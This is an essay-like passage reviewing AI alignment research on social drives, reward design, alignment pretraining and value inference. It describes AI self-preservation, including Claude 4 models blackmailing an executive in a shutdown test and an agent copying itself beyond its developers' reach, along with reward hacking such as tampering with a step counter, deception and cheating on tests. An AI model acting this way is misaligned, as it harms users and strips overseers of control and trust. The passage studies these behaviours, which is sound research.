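Byrnes traces much of ordinary morality to the approval reward. People can get a little of it by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he suspects that many do this thousands of times a day and call it pride. This would explain why people follow norms when they are alone, which Locke could explain only by a God who sees what they do in private. A reader of *Social drives 2*, the sequel, objected that a wish for approval can sustain a norm but can't start one, since somebody must already approve of the behaviour. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested that norms begin for other reasons and that approval then sustains them.

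All this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes openly says that parts of it are speculative. He is sure of the division into two systems and the crude detectors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and least confident about the particular drives. He can't say which neurons carry the flag. Some evidence comes from rats, which free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it. But he points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would require a far simpler circuit.

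Even if Byrnes is right, social drives don't amount to reliable values. A person who finds someone else's suffering unpleasant can help, but she can also look away, decide that the sufferer deserved it or persuade herself that he is fine. Byrnes expects all of these responses. People also feel sympathy for teddy bears and have failed to feel it for slaves. An AI with a faithful copy of the circuit would have human kindness but also human failings, including the ability to hate.

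### Whether empathy needs a drive of its own

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding new ones will be from their resemblance to old ones. Seeing someone else being hugged resembles being hugged, so it should produce some of the same good feeling. On this account, evolution more often had to limit empathy than create it, for example by switching it off for rivals.

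In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes responds with an analogy to tofu and feta. The two look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time. After the first bite, the child's brain gives the two foods separate values, and nobody past infancy confuses them. Similarly, a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, but it would soon learn that it feels nothing when other people are hugged.

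One commenter replied that in a very social species the welfare of others predicts one's own. For example, a child whose parents are content gets fed. Byrnes said that this stops being true when the child grows up and earns a living, and that people drop many childhood habits once they are no longer useful. As a child he had learned that he mustn't drive a car, and he dropped that belief as soon as he was old enough. The commenter still had a point, because adults also depend on other people and usually benefit from being nice to them. But this explains niceness only where it benefits the person being nice, and some people have endured torture for the sake of others.

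*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a simulation that bears on this disagreement. Agents learned by reinforcement to keep their own energy at a healthy level, and some could help a partner that was short of food. Agents that could only observe the partner's energy level did not learn to help, but agents did help when the experimenters made the partner's hunger disturb the agent's own state. These agents were very simple, and a more complex learner might generalise in the way Millidge describes. Still, the result fits Byrnes's view that knowing how someone feels is not in itself a reason to care.

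### Byrnes's case against Silver and Sutton

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from its own experience. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that an agent built on their plan would be callous by default, cooperating with people while that served its interests and betraying them when it no longer did.

Byrnes begins with what an agent can learn by watching people. Suppose it sees Ahmed join a queue and come away with ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds if one joins the queue. This gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most humans would also feel slightly inclined to copy Ahmed, particularly if they admire him, but Byrnes attributes that to their social drives. An agent without those drives would treat everything it learned about people,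 including what hurts them, simply as information. Hume similarly argued that knowing a fact does not motivate anyone who has no relevant desire.

Training such an agent to behave well helps less than one might expect. A developer can punish a lie only when someone detects it, so the agent is punished only when it gets caught. It could learn not to lie, or it could learn not to get caught. Both lessons fit the training equally well, as kindness and flattery did in shard theory's example of the smiling friend, and Byrnes expects the agent to learn the one that earns more reward.

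*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) presents this as a general property of algorithms that search for the action that best achieves an objective ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). Even a harmless goal like keeping somebody happy turns into maximising the probability that he is happy, and the best plan may then be to drug him. Byrnes largely exempts present-day language models, because they learned how to behave by imitating human text. But he thinks that any AI that goes far beyond what humans know will have to rely on search and reward, and that the exemption will then no longer apply.

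Developers often fix bad behaviour by changing the reward or the environment after seeing what a trained agent does. When an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, its developers could have added rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this approach to work for years and make a lot of money, but to fail once an agent can anticipate its developers' interventions and plan around them. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that thinks its developers may switch it off hides its intentions or copies itself somewhere they can't reach. There may be warning signs before that, such as a clumsy attempt at deception, but the developers would correct that behaviour too and think they had fixed the problem.

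Silver and Sutton's answer was to let the user's feedback adjust the reward. Byrnes replies that this only chooses among reward functions, which doesn't help if they are all bad. In the fitness example, suppose the agent straps the user's step counter to a paint shaker, which registers 60,000 steps, and drugs her so that she sleeps for twelve hours. This plan scores 60 + 12 = 72 under the original formula, compared with 16 for a walk after lunch. Under the revised formula, which gives sleep five times the weight, it scores 60 + 60 = 120, compared with 48. The plan scores higher than the walk under any positive weights because it does better on both measurements. Developers could add more measurements, such as signs of distress, but the agent could tamper with those too.

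Byrnes offers to find the loophole in any reward function that someone writes down. He has not proved that every possible reward function has one, and he suspects that a good reward function exists.

Another problem is that an agent chooses plans by its learned estimate of what is good, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. If the plan is to escape or to block future changes, that is too late. People use this delay to protect themselves. Someone who fears addiction refuses a drug that his brain would reward, and an alcoholic may take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible in a person, but a developer would be alarmed to find an agent changing its own rewards.

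### What his critics say

Several readers thought that commercial pressure would solve the problem. They argued that an agent that games its rewards writes papers that don't hold up and code that doesn't run, so companies can't build very capable agents without learning to specify what they want. Byrnes answered that a company needs only a reward button. The company can tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, and staff can press the button once the money has been in the bank for a while. The agent would be useful and profitable until it could seize the button.

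But he concedes that this wouldn't work for every task. An agent that wants the button pressed would write safety research that convinces people, whether or not it is correct. He makes the same point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), and adds that experts already disagree about which safety plans would work, so some of them must have found a wrong argument convincing. One critic replied that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. That is true of a proof, but less clear for a plan whose failure would show only after the agent could do harm.

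Another reader wondered whether reward training would produce a schemer. It might instead produce a bundle of habits and aversions, as it seems to in people, who are fairly clever but don't calculate everything. Byrnes replied that the outcome would be the same whether the agent was thinking about its reward or just found callousness natural. This misses part of the objection, because a habit of telling the truth may continue even where lying would be rewarded. How long the habit lasts depends on how thoroughly later training removes it. Byrnes assumes that training never stops and eventually removes every habit that isn't rewarded.

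A commenter addressed that assumption in a 2026 reply, arguing that if developers keep training an AI's character for as long as it learns, good values will keep getting reinforced and the AI will more likely than not stay decent. The AI could also interpret new experience in light of the values it already has, as people do. Byrnes doubts that this can last through centuries of independent discovery, during which nearly everything the AI learned would come from whatever objective was used to select new ideas. Neither has evidence from an experiment on that scale.

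Some readers also asked why sociopathy is so alarming, since human sociopaths mostly live among other people without killing anyone. Laws and other people's vigilance restrain them. The usual answer is that an agent much more capable than humans could get around both. Sutton has suggested that suspicion of AI is better evidence about the people who feel it than about systems that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies with the example of the Europeans who arrived in the Americas. They could have profited from fair trade with the people they met, but found it more profitable to kill them and take what they had.

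### Proposals to give AI built-in motives

The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that AI systems smarter than people would try to survive and gain control, and that trying to keep them submissive would fail. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts", though he admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. One weakness of the comparison is that mothers also often overrule their babies.

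Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, responded that he had been proposing something like this for years. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent with an "intrinsic cost" module that engineers hard-wire and training can't change. The module measures the agent's discomfort, as pain and hunger do for an animal, and the agent plans its actions to keep that discomfort low. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the main objectives he would hard-wire, along with many simpler rules, such as not running people over.

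Ali Minai's position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people should judge general AI by what they know of animals and humans, the only general intelligence that exists so far. In Minai's view, an AI's innate characteristics should keep its behaviour within limits that people can understand and live with, even if its values never match theirs exactly.

All of these proposals face the objection that nobody knows how to write the drive. An engineer can easily hard-wire discomfort at a low battery, because a gauge measures the charge. Empathy requires a module that detects when someone is suffering, and the engineer has to build it before the AI has any concept of a person. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls LeCun's treatment of the problem cursory and flawed, but credits LeCun with having a proposal at all. He complains that a 300-page textbook on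 reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

One of Byrnes's readers thinks the answer is a reward that makes agents cautious. If w is what the agent would ordinarily earn, it would receive

u = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α makes it more cautious. With α = 1, a certain gain of 2 is worth about 0.86, while an even chance of a million or nothing is worth only 0.5, so the agent turns down the gamble. This could discourage a risky bid for power. But the paint shaker involves no gamble if the agent is sure it won't get caught, and the formula doesn't help anyone decide what w should measure.

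Byrnes responds to the objection by arguing that the drive must be possible, because most people have it. Researchers could find out how the human version works and adapt it. In his view, the human drive responds to thoughts as well as behaviour, while nearly all the rewards in AI research depend only on what an agent does or what happens in the world. An engineer might imitate the drive by training a small network to recognise, from an AI's internal activity, when the AI is thinking about somebody in pain, and lowering the AI's reward whenever it does. But the AI might then learn to avoid the thought instead of relieving the pain, as people do when they look away. Byrnes spent four months in 2026 working on applying human social drives to AI, and he still describes the code as an unsolved problem.

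### Searching for the right reward

Evolution produced social drives without understanding them, so engineers might find one by search. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated creatures evolve on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where they had to find plants to eat and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and never changed during its life. The other chose its actions and learned to favour those that improved the evaluation. The experimenters supplied no reward, so creatures that inherited poor evaluations learned harmful behaviour and died. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest, and those that could only learn did better than those that could only evolve.

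Around 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked what the best inherited reward would look like. One of their agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers measured the agent's fitness under many different reward functions. The best one also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, even though thirst didn't count in the fitness score. The extra reward helped because the agent couldn't learn the value of water quickly enough without it.

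A learner with limited time and ability does best with rewards that differ from the goal its designer cares about. *medR* (2026) applies this idea to systems that learn from hospital records how to treat critical-care patients. It rewards the system for keeping the patient's body stable, avoiding uncertainty and keeping costs down. Most built-in drives in AI research encourage curiosity, but a system that tried unfamiliar treatments out of curiosity could kill a patient.

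Theorists agree that appealing to bodily needs doesn't avoid the search. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that theories deriving reward from bodily balance still rely on evolution to explain where the right balance comes from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests making artificial worlds more like nature, for example by limiting the available energy, so that agents can develop their own preferences.

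*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a successor to the early experiments, uses evolution to set the strength of three drives, which its designers chose in advance and modelled on stages of a child's development. One drive rewards the agent for visibly changing its surroundings, and none of the three concerns anyone else. The reward for completing the task stays at full strength, so evolution sets only how much the drives add to it.

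A search for social drives would also need a measure of success. In natural selection, that measure was the number of descendants, and it produced spite along with compassion. Engineers who want only compassion would have to score agents on how well they treat others, but an agent that helps only when watched would score as well as one that always helps. They would also have to run the search in simulations populated mostly by other agents, so even agents with a genuine drive to care might care about each other but not about humans.

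## The view that human text supplies the missing values

If an AI system can learn kindness from what people have written, engineers may not need to design or evolve a drive to be kind. People have spent thousands of years describing kindness, arguing about it and blaming those who lack it, and a language model is trained on far more of this writing than any person could read. On this view, a network that starts with random weights can acquire good values from experience because its experience consists largely of people's judgements.

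### Locke's child and a language model

A language model looks like a modern version of Locke's white paper, and parts of the comparison work well.

| | Hayy or Locke's child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What favours some outcomes | Hunger, pain and a desire for happiness, from birth | At first only a score for predicting text, with rewards for behaviour much later |
| Experience | Sights, sounds and touch | Text, most of which people wrote |
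| Moral education | Praise, blame, law and fear of God | Chosen examples, feedback on its answers and rewards |

The comparison between a child and a language model is weakest for appetites. A child wants things before it knows much, and keeps wanting them after its lessons stop. The prediction score isn't much like hunger, because a model scores as well for predicting a cruel sentence as a kind one. Training that rewards good behaviour begins only after the model has learned most of what it knows.

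Text also differs from sensation in that a model reading about a killing usually also reads what somebody thought of it. When Hayy saw one raven kill another, he had to judge the killing for himself. Locke's child hears about duty from one nurse and a few neighbours, but a model has read many people's conflicting opinions by the time its moral education begins.

### What feedback can add

Language models train on far more text in pretraining than in post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), each model first trained on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Post-training then added about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

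Turing's limit on how much rewards can teach applies here too. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so 270,000 choices convey no more information than about 17 pages of text. (The answers convey more, but they are also text.) That is very little for teaching a morality to an untrained network, but plenty for selecting one that a network can already represent, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of a million.

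In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed a theory along these lines called the persona selection model. Text is easier to predict if you know what sort of person is speaking, so a network learns to imitate many sorts of speaker during pretraining. Post-training then turns one of these characters, or a mixture of them, into the assistant that users talk to.

A system that learns only from rewards, without human data, is much closer to Hayy on his island. The "superlearner" that Silver's company is planning would be one example. Feedback can't select a human idea of fairness in such a system unless the system has developed one by itself. Hayy, similarly, had no idea of theft until Asâl told him about it.

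### Millidge's case that people learn values the same way

Beren Millidge, whose argument about empathy Byrnes rejected, thinks that people also get most of their values from language. He offers the following account as speculation:

1. Innate rewards for things like food and warmth teach a child some basic habits.
2. The child's brain learns to predict what it hears, much as a language model does, and forms concepts such as fairness and cowardice. These become prominent because people talk about them constantly and because they help to predict how others will act.
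3. The brain's reward system attaches feelings to the concepts. Words like "good" already have pleasant associations, and adults praise the child for living up to them.
4. Once a person is fed and safe, her innate rewards give her little guidance about what to do next. She falls back on what someone in her position is supposed to do, which she has learned from her culture.

The account explains how approval can spread from one idea to another without a logical connection. Suppose a woman supports a party for its tax policy and keeps hearing about its farming policy at the same time. She comes to link the two, and some of her approval spreads to the farming policy, although neither policy implies the other. Millidge thinks that much propaganda works this way. His account also explains how someone can become a vegetarian after reading one book, which was a difficult case for shard theory. New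 text can rearrange a person's concepts without any new reward.

If Millidge is right, an AI trained on human writing should form concepts of value much like ours, and those concepts should become more accurate as it becomes more capable. It might even follow the values people profess more closely than people do, since it has no hunger or lust to conflict with them. He therefore disagrees with Byrnes about which parts of the brain to study, and would look at learned concepts before innate rewards. He regards forming the concepts as the easy part, and is less sure that training can make an AI pursue them or that they would withstand strong pressure to score well.

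The third step is the weak point. Sociopaths grow up hearing the same language as everyone else and know what "cruel" means. Praise also has to feel good before it can make anything else feel good, and Byrnes would say that this requires an innate social drive. So Millidge explains where the content of people's values comes from better than he explains why people care about them. In a language model, post-training would have to take the place of the praise a child receives.

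### Bad examples in the text

One objection is that people write about vice as well as virtue. The web contains propaganda, fraud and many stories in which intelligent machines betray their makers. A model that learns from those stories how an AI behaves might behave the same way.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights and varying only the text about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
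- The filtered model read web text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the material.
- The misalignment model read ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions.
- The alignment model read ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

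The artificial documents included research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and film plots. The researchers then gave every model 4,174 questions with two answers each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned answer always offered the AI some advantage, such as survival or resources. The documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers left out the scenarios in the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

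This table shows the share of misaligned answers when the prompt identified the model as an AI. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Covered scenarios, before post-training | New scenarios, before post-training | Covered scenarios, after post-training | New scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
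| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Ordinary text about AI made the models worse, but adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The difference also remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When both models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the alignment model.

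Surprisingly, the misalignment model ended up better than the unfiltered one, possibly because post-training has a clearer target when a model has a clear idea of bad behaviour. But models trained on the bad documents only near the end of pretraining stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, and Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference.

These results fit the idea that training selects among values a model can already represent. All four models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens about how people treat one another, so they had presumably learned much the same things about ordinary morality. They differed in how they predicted an AI would behave. But the effect was fairly narrow, and the models scored about the same on tests of broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Training on public-domain fiction rewritten to include good AI characters,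 such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn, also helped much less than training on documents about the dangerous situations.

### Values from the first document

If early training text matters this much, developers could add moral commentary to it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They took about 10% of the training documents, half of them harmful and half harmless, and had another AI model write short first-person reflections judging each passage by a written constitution. The reflections made up only about half a percent of the training text.

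The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They included the reflections throughout one model's pretraining, added the same reflections only near the end of another's, and left them out for an ordinary model. All three then had the same post-training, with example answers written in the voice of the reflections.

The early start made a large difference on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that somebody has faked the results of a drug trial and must decide whether to report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model with early reflections chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the model that read the reflections late. Its top values were truthfulness and justice, while the other models' were learning and creativity.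 In a smaller experiment, using a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the gaps were about 2 and 4 points, so the benefit may grow with scale.

The assistant picked up some of what the model learned in pretraining without being taught it again. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution, the early model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. But the model did not automatically act on the values it had learned. Post-training had to connect the assistant to the character in the reflections. When post-training used conventional answers instead of answers in that character's voice, most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared.

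### Whether later training undoes the lesson

A value acquired from text has limited use if the next round of training removes it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that further training can remove such a value quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, they trained a finished model with 8 billion weights on roughly 2,500 artificial documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports, in which concern for animals led to better results. The documents never told the model to care about animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion towards them, while a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions scored 40%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers.

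The researchers then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were 52%. The advantage had disappeared, although the paper's introduction describes the gains as surviving later training. More encouragingly, documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards humans, whom they never mentioned, and this effect survived a round of ordinary training.

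Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat training as a way of compressing all the data a model has seen. Let P be the amount of pretraining text and A the amount of material used to teach good behaviour. If someone then trains the model on a little new data, its fit to the two older sets gets worse by ΔP and ΔA, where roughly

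P × ΔP = A × ΔA.

If there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as there is text of lessons in good behaviour, the model's fit to those lessons worsens about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Similarly, the weaker of two springs joined end to end stretches further when pulled.

To test this, Ji and colleagues trained small models first on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models with more good training started out better, but they also deteriorated faster before levelling off. Larger models and models with more pretraining deteriorated faster still. The speed of the decline and the levelling off are better evidence for elasticity than the decline itself, since training on unsafe answers would be expected to make a model less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026)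 adds that the examples most likely to trigger the return to pretrained behaviour are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

Elasticity works against values that developers add at the end of training, but it could help preserve values learned from the pretraining text. Minder and colleagues found some support for this when they trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became worse at following the constitution, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. The models' resistance to requests for harmful help was less durable. Such requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% of the time afterward, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented nearly all of this damage.

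### Knowing a value and holding it

A model can represent honesty without being honest, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. This objection applies to the tests as well. When a small model picks the good answer to a question about an AI, its choice shows what it predicts an AI would do. The model itself may act differently when given a real task and a chance to cheat.

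The gap between predicting honest behavior and behaving honestly is probably narrower for a language model than for a person. The model acts by producing text, so if it predicts what an honest assistant would write next, and writes it, it has behaved honestly. But its honesty is reliable only if it keeps playing that character when circumstances change.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional scenario in which one of Anthropic's Claude models learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers think the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, because their safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, had not covered situations where they could act on their own. In a related test,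 Claude misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a different name.

In scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this to 15%. With a second set of examples, in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets showed the right action, so the reasons seem to account for most of the improvement.

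The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave careful advice based on its constitution. Training on these produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour. This is more convincing than success on the temptations alone, because the model itself faced no dilemma in the training examples and had to apply its advice to users to its own case.

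The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Stories had little effect in the earlier experiments by Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models in those experiments were much smaller or because the stories in this study spelled out the characters' reasoning.

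Models that could recall the constitution better also behaved better, which suggests that they had not merely memorised it. But the models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has not fully adopted the character. Further training on good answers did not close the gap.

### What reward training leaves behind

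Byrnes expects that as developers rely more on rewards, language models will lose the protection they get from imitating people. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the character they installed would survive reinforcement learning, which AI companies already run with as much computing power as pretraining.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using examples and rewards for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, and included no safety training.

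On the two-choice questions from the original study, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average. The researchers suggest that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may make the topic more prominent to a model. Their experiment added the documents late and used only one kind of document, so it doesn't rule out the stronger effects that Minder and colleagues found from early reflections.

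On every conversation test except the one for blackmail, the models' behaviour improved as reward training went on, even though the training didn't specifically reward good behaviour. So reward training can overwhelm the effect of particular documents without destroying everything a model has learned from human text.

The effect of training with rewards depends largely on which behaviour is rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded several versions of a model for harmless behaviour, and those that had first read about the constitution kept their advantage throughout this training. Anthropic has used these methods in every model released since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the tests for blackmail and similar misconduct. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly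 and persistently beneficial models* that its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas they hadn't trained it on, and that the improvement held when people tried to make the model misbehave.

In both cases, the rewards favoured the values developers wanted to preserve. But rewards for finishing a task can favour cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents and stories to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage it.

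## The view that observation never fixes values without added assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI system can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, however much of it the system observes. Its conclusions about their values depend on what it assumes about their mistakes, and it can't get those assumptions from their behaviour. This matters because developers who train a model with rewards have to decide in advance which behaviour is good, and they could leave more of that decision to the evidence if observation alone were enough.

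### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a learner is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is used to look for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. This is useful when nobody can write the reward down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what number a robot should maximise.

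A typical program works like this:

1. It guesses a reward for each action in each situation.
2. It calculates how a person with those rewards would act.
3. It compares the result with what people actually did.
4. It adjusts the rewards to bring the two closer together, and repeats the process until they match.

To do the calculation, the program needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Many programs assume that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of each option proportional to

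e^(β × value of the option),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road on 73% of days and the motorway on the rest. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is e¹, so β times the difference in value must be 1. If β is 1, she values the coast road one unit more than the motorway. If β is 10, she values it only a tenth of a unit more. And if β were −1, so that she tended to choose what she liked less, the same trips would show that she prefers the motorway. Programs exclude that possibility by requiring β to be positive.

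With assumptions like these, the method can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a Google project that used data from 110 million trips to infer how drivers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. They add that economists independently developed almost the same mathematics and had the same difficulty, since several different rewards can explain the same choices.

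### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with four terms:

- A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the person wants.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.
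- A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and that reward would do exactly what this person does.

On this view, an observer couldn't identify a person's reward even if it knew their whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. An observer that knew this much would have nothing left to learn by watching.

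**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

This proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They add that behaviour also rules out few planners, because any planner able to produce the behaviour fits it when paired with some reward function. They regard the theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

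Three compatible pairs are available for any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** The reward is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so everything she does is exactly what she wants.
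- **The double negative.** The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Everything she does is exactly what she wants least.

### Cake every evening

Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every evening and says every morning that she regrets it. If an evening without cake is worth 0 to her, at least four pairs fit. The last three in the table are the degenerate ones.

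| Explanation | Planner | Reward for eating cake | Why she eats it | Why she says she regrets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Counts tonight in full and tomorrow at a quarter; speaks honestly in the morning | −0.6 (0.4 tonight, −1 tomorrow) | 0.4 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.15, which is more than 0 | The cake did her more harm than good |
| Pleasing herself | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | She wants cake | She likes saying it |
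| Habit | Ignores rewards | 0 | She always does | She always does |
| Self-sabotage | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | It is what she wants least | She hates saying it |

All four explanations predict the same behavior every evening and morning, so watching her for another thousand days would not help anyone choose between them. Most people would still dismiss habit and self-sabotage, at least in these extreme forms, and wonder whether she is weak-willed or just making a polite remark about her diet.

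Suppose an assistant does her shopping for 30 days, and she eats cake whenever there is some. The assistant's loss is the highest total reward it could have given her minus the total she gets. For example, if she is weak-willed and it always buys cake, the loss is 30 × 0.6 = 18.

| If the true explanation is | Loss if it always buys cake | Loss if it never does | Loss if it buys cake for 15 evenings |
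|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Pleasing herself | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-sabotage | 30 | 0 | 15 |

She loses 18 if the assistant wrongly believes she is pleasing herself, and 30 if it wrongly believes she is weak-willed. If it buys cake on k evenings, she loses 30 − k if she is pleasing herself and k if she is sabotaging herself. Those two losses always add up to 30, so buying cake for half the month limits her loss to 15, and no other plan has a lower worst case.

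The same limit holds in general. Armstrong and Mindermann take it from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for any policy π an assistant follows,

max over R of loss(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of loss(π′, R).

Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. To see why, take the reward function R and the policy π′ that together produce this largest loss, M. Under R, π′ is the worst policy and scores M less than the best. The assistant's policy scores somewhere between them. Its loss is its distance from the best score if the true reward is R, and its distance from the worst score if the true reward is −R. These distances add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour is consistent with both R and −R.

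*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result about assistants that learn from a person's records. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of them, however long the records are. The paper adds that a reliable statement of preference or an experiment can distinguish the two worlds.

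An experiment on the cake-eater would also need interpreting. In the morning, the assistant could offer her a lock for the cake tin. If she accepts, most people would conclude that she is weak-willed. But someone who thinks she always does what she likes could say that she also likes accepting locks.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a bias toward simple explanations does not rule out pairs like these, even though the pairs look contrived. Ordinary learners use such a bias to get around the no-free-lunch theorems.

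They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
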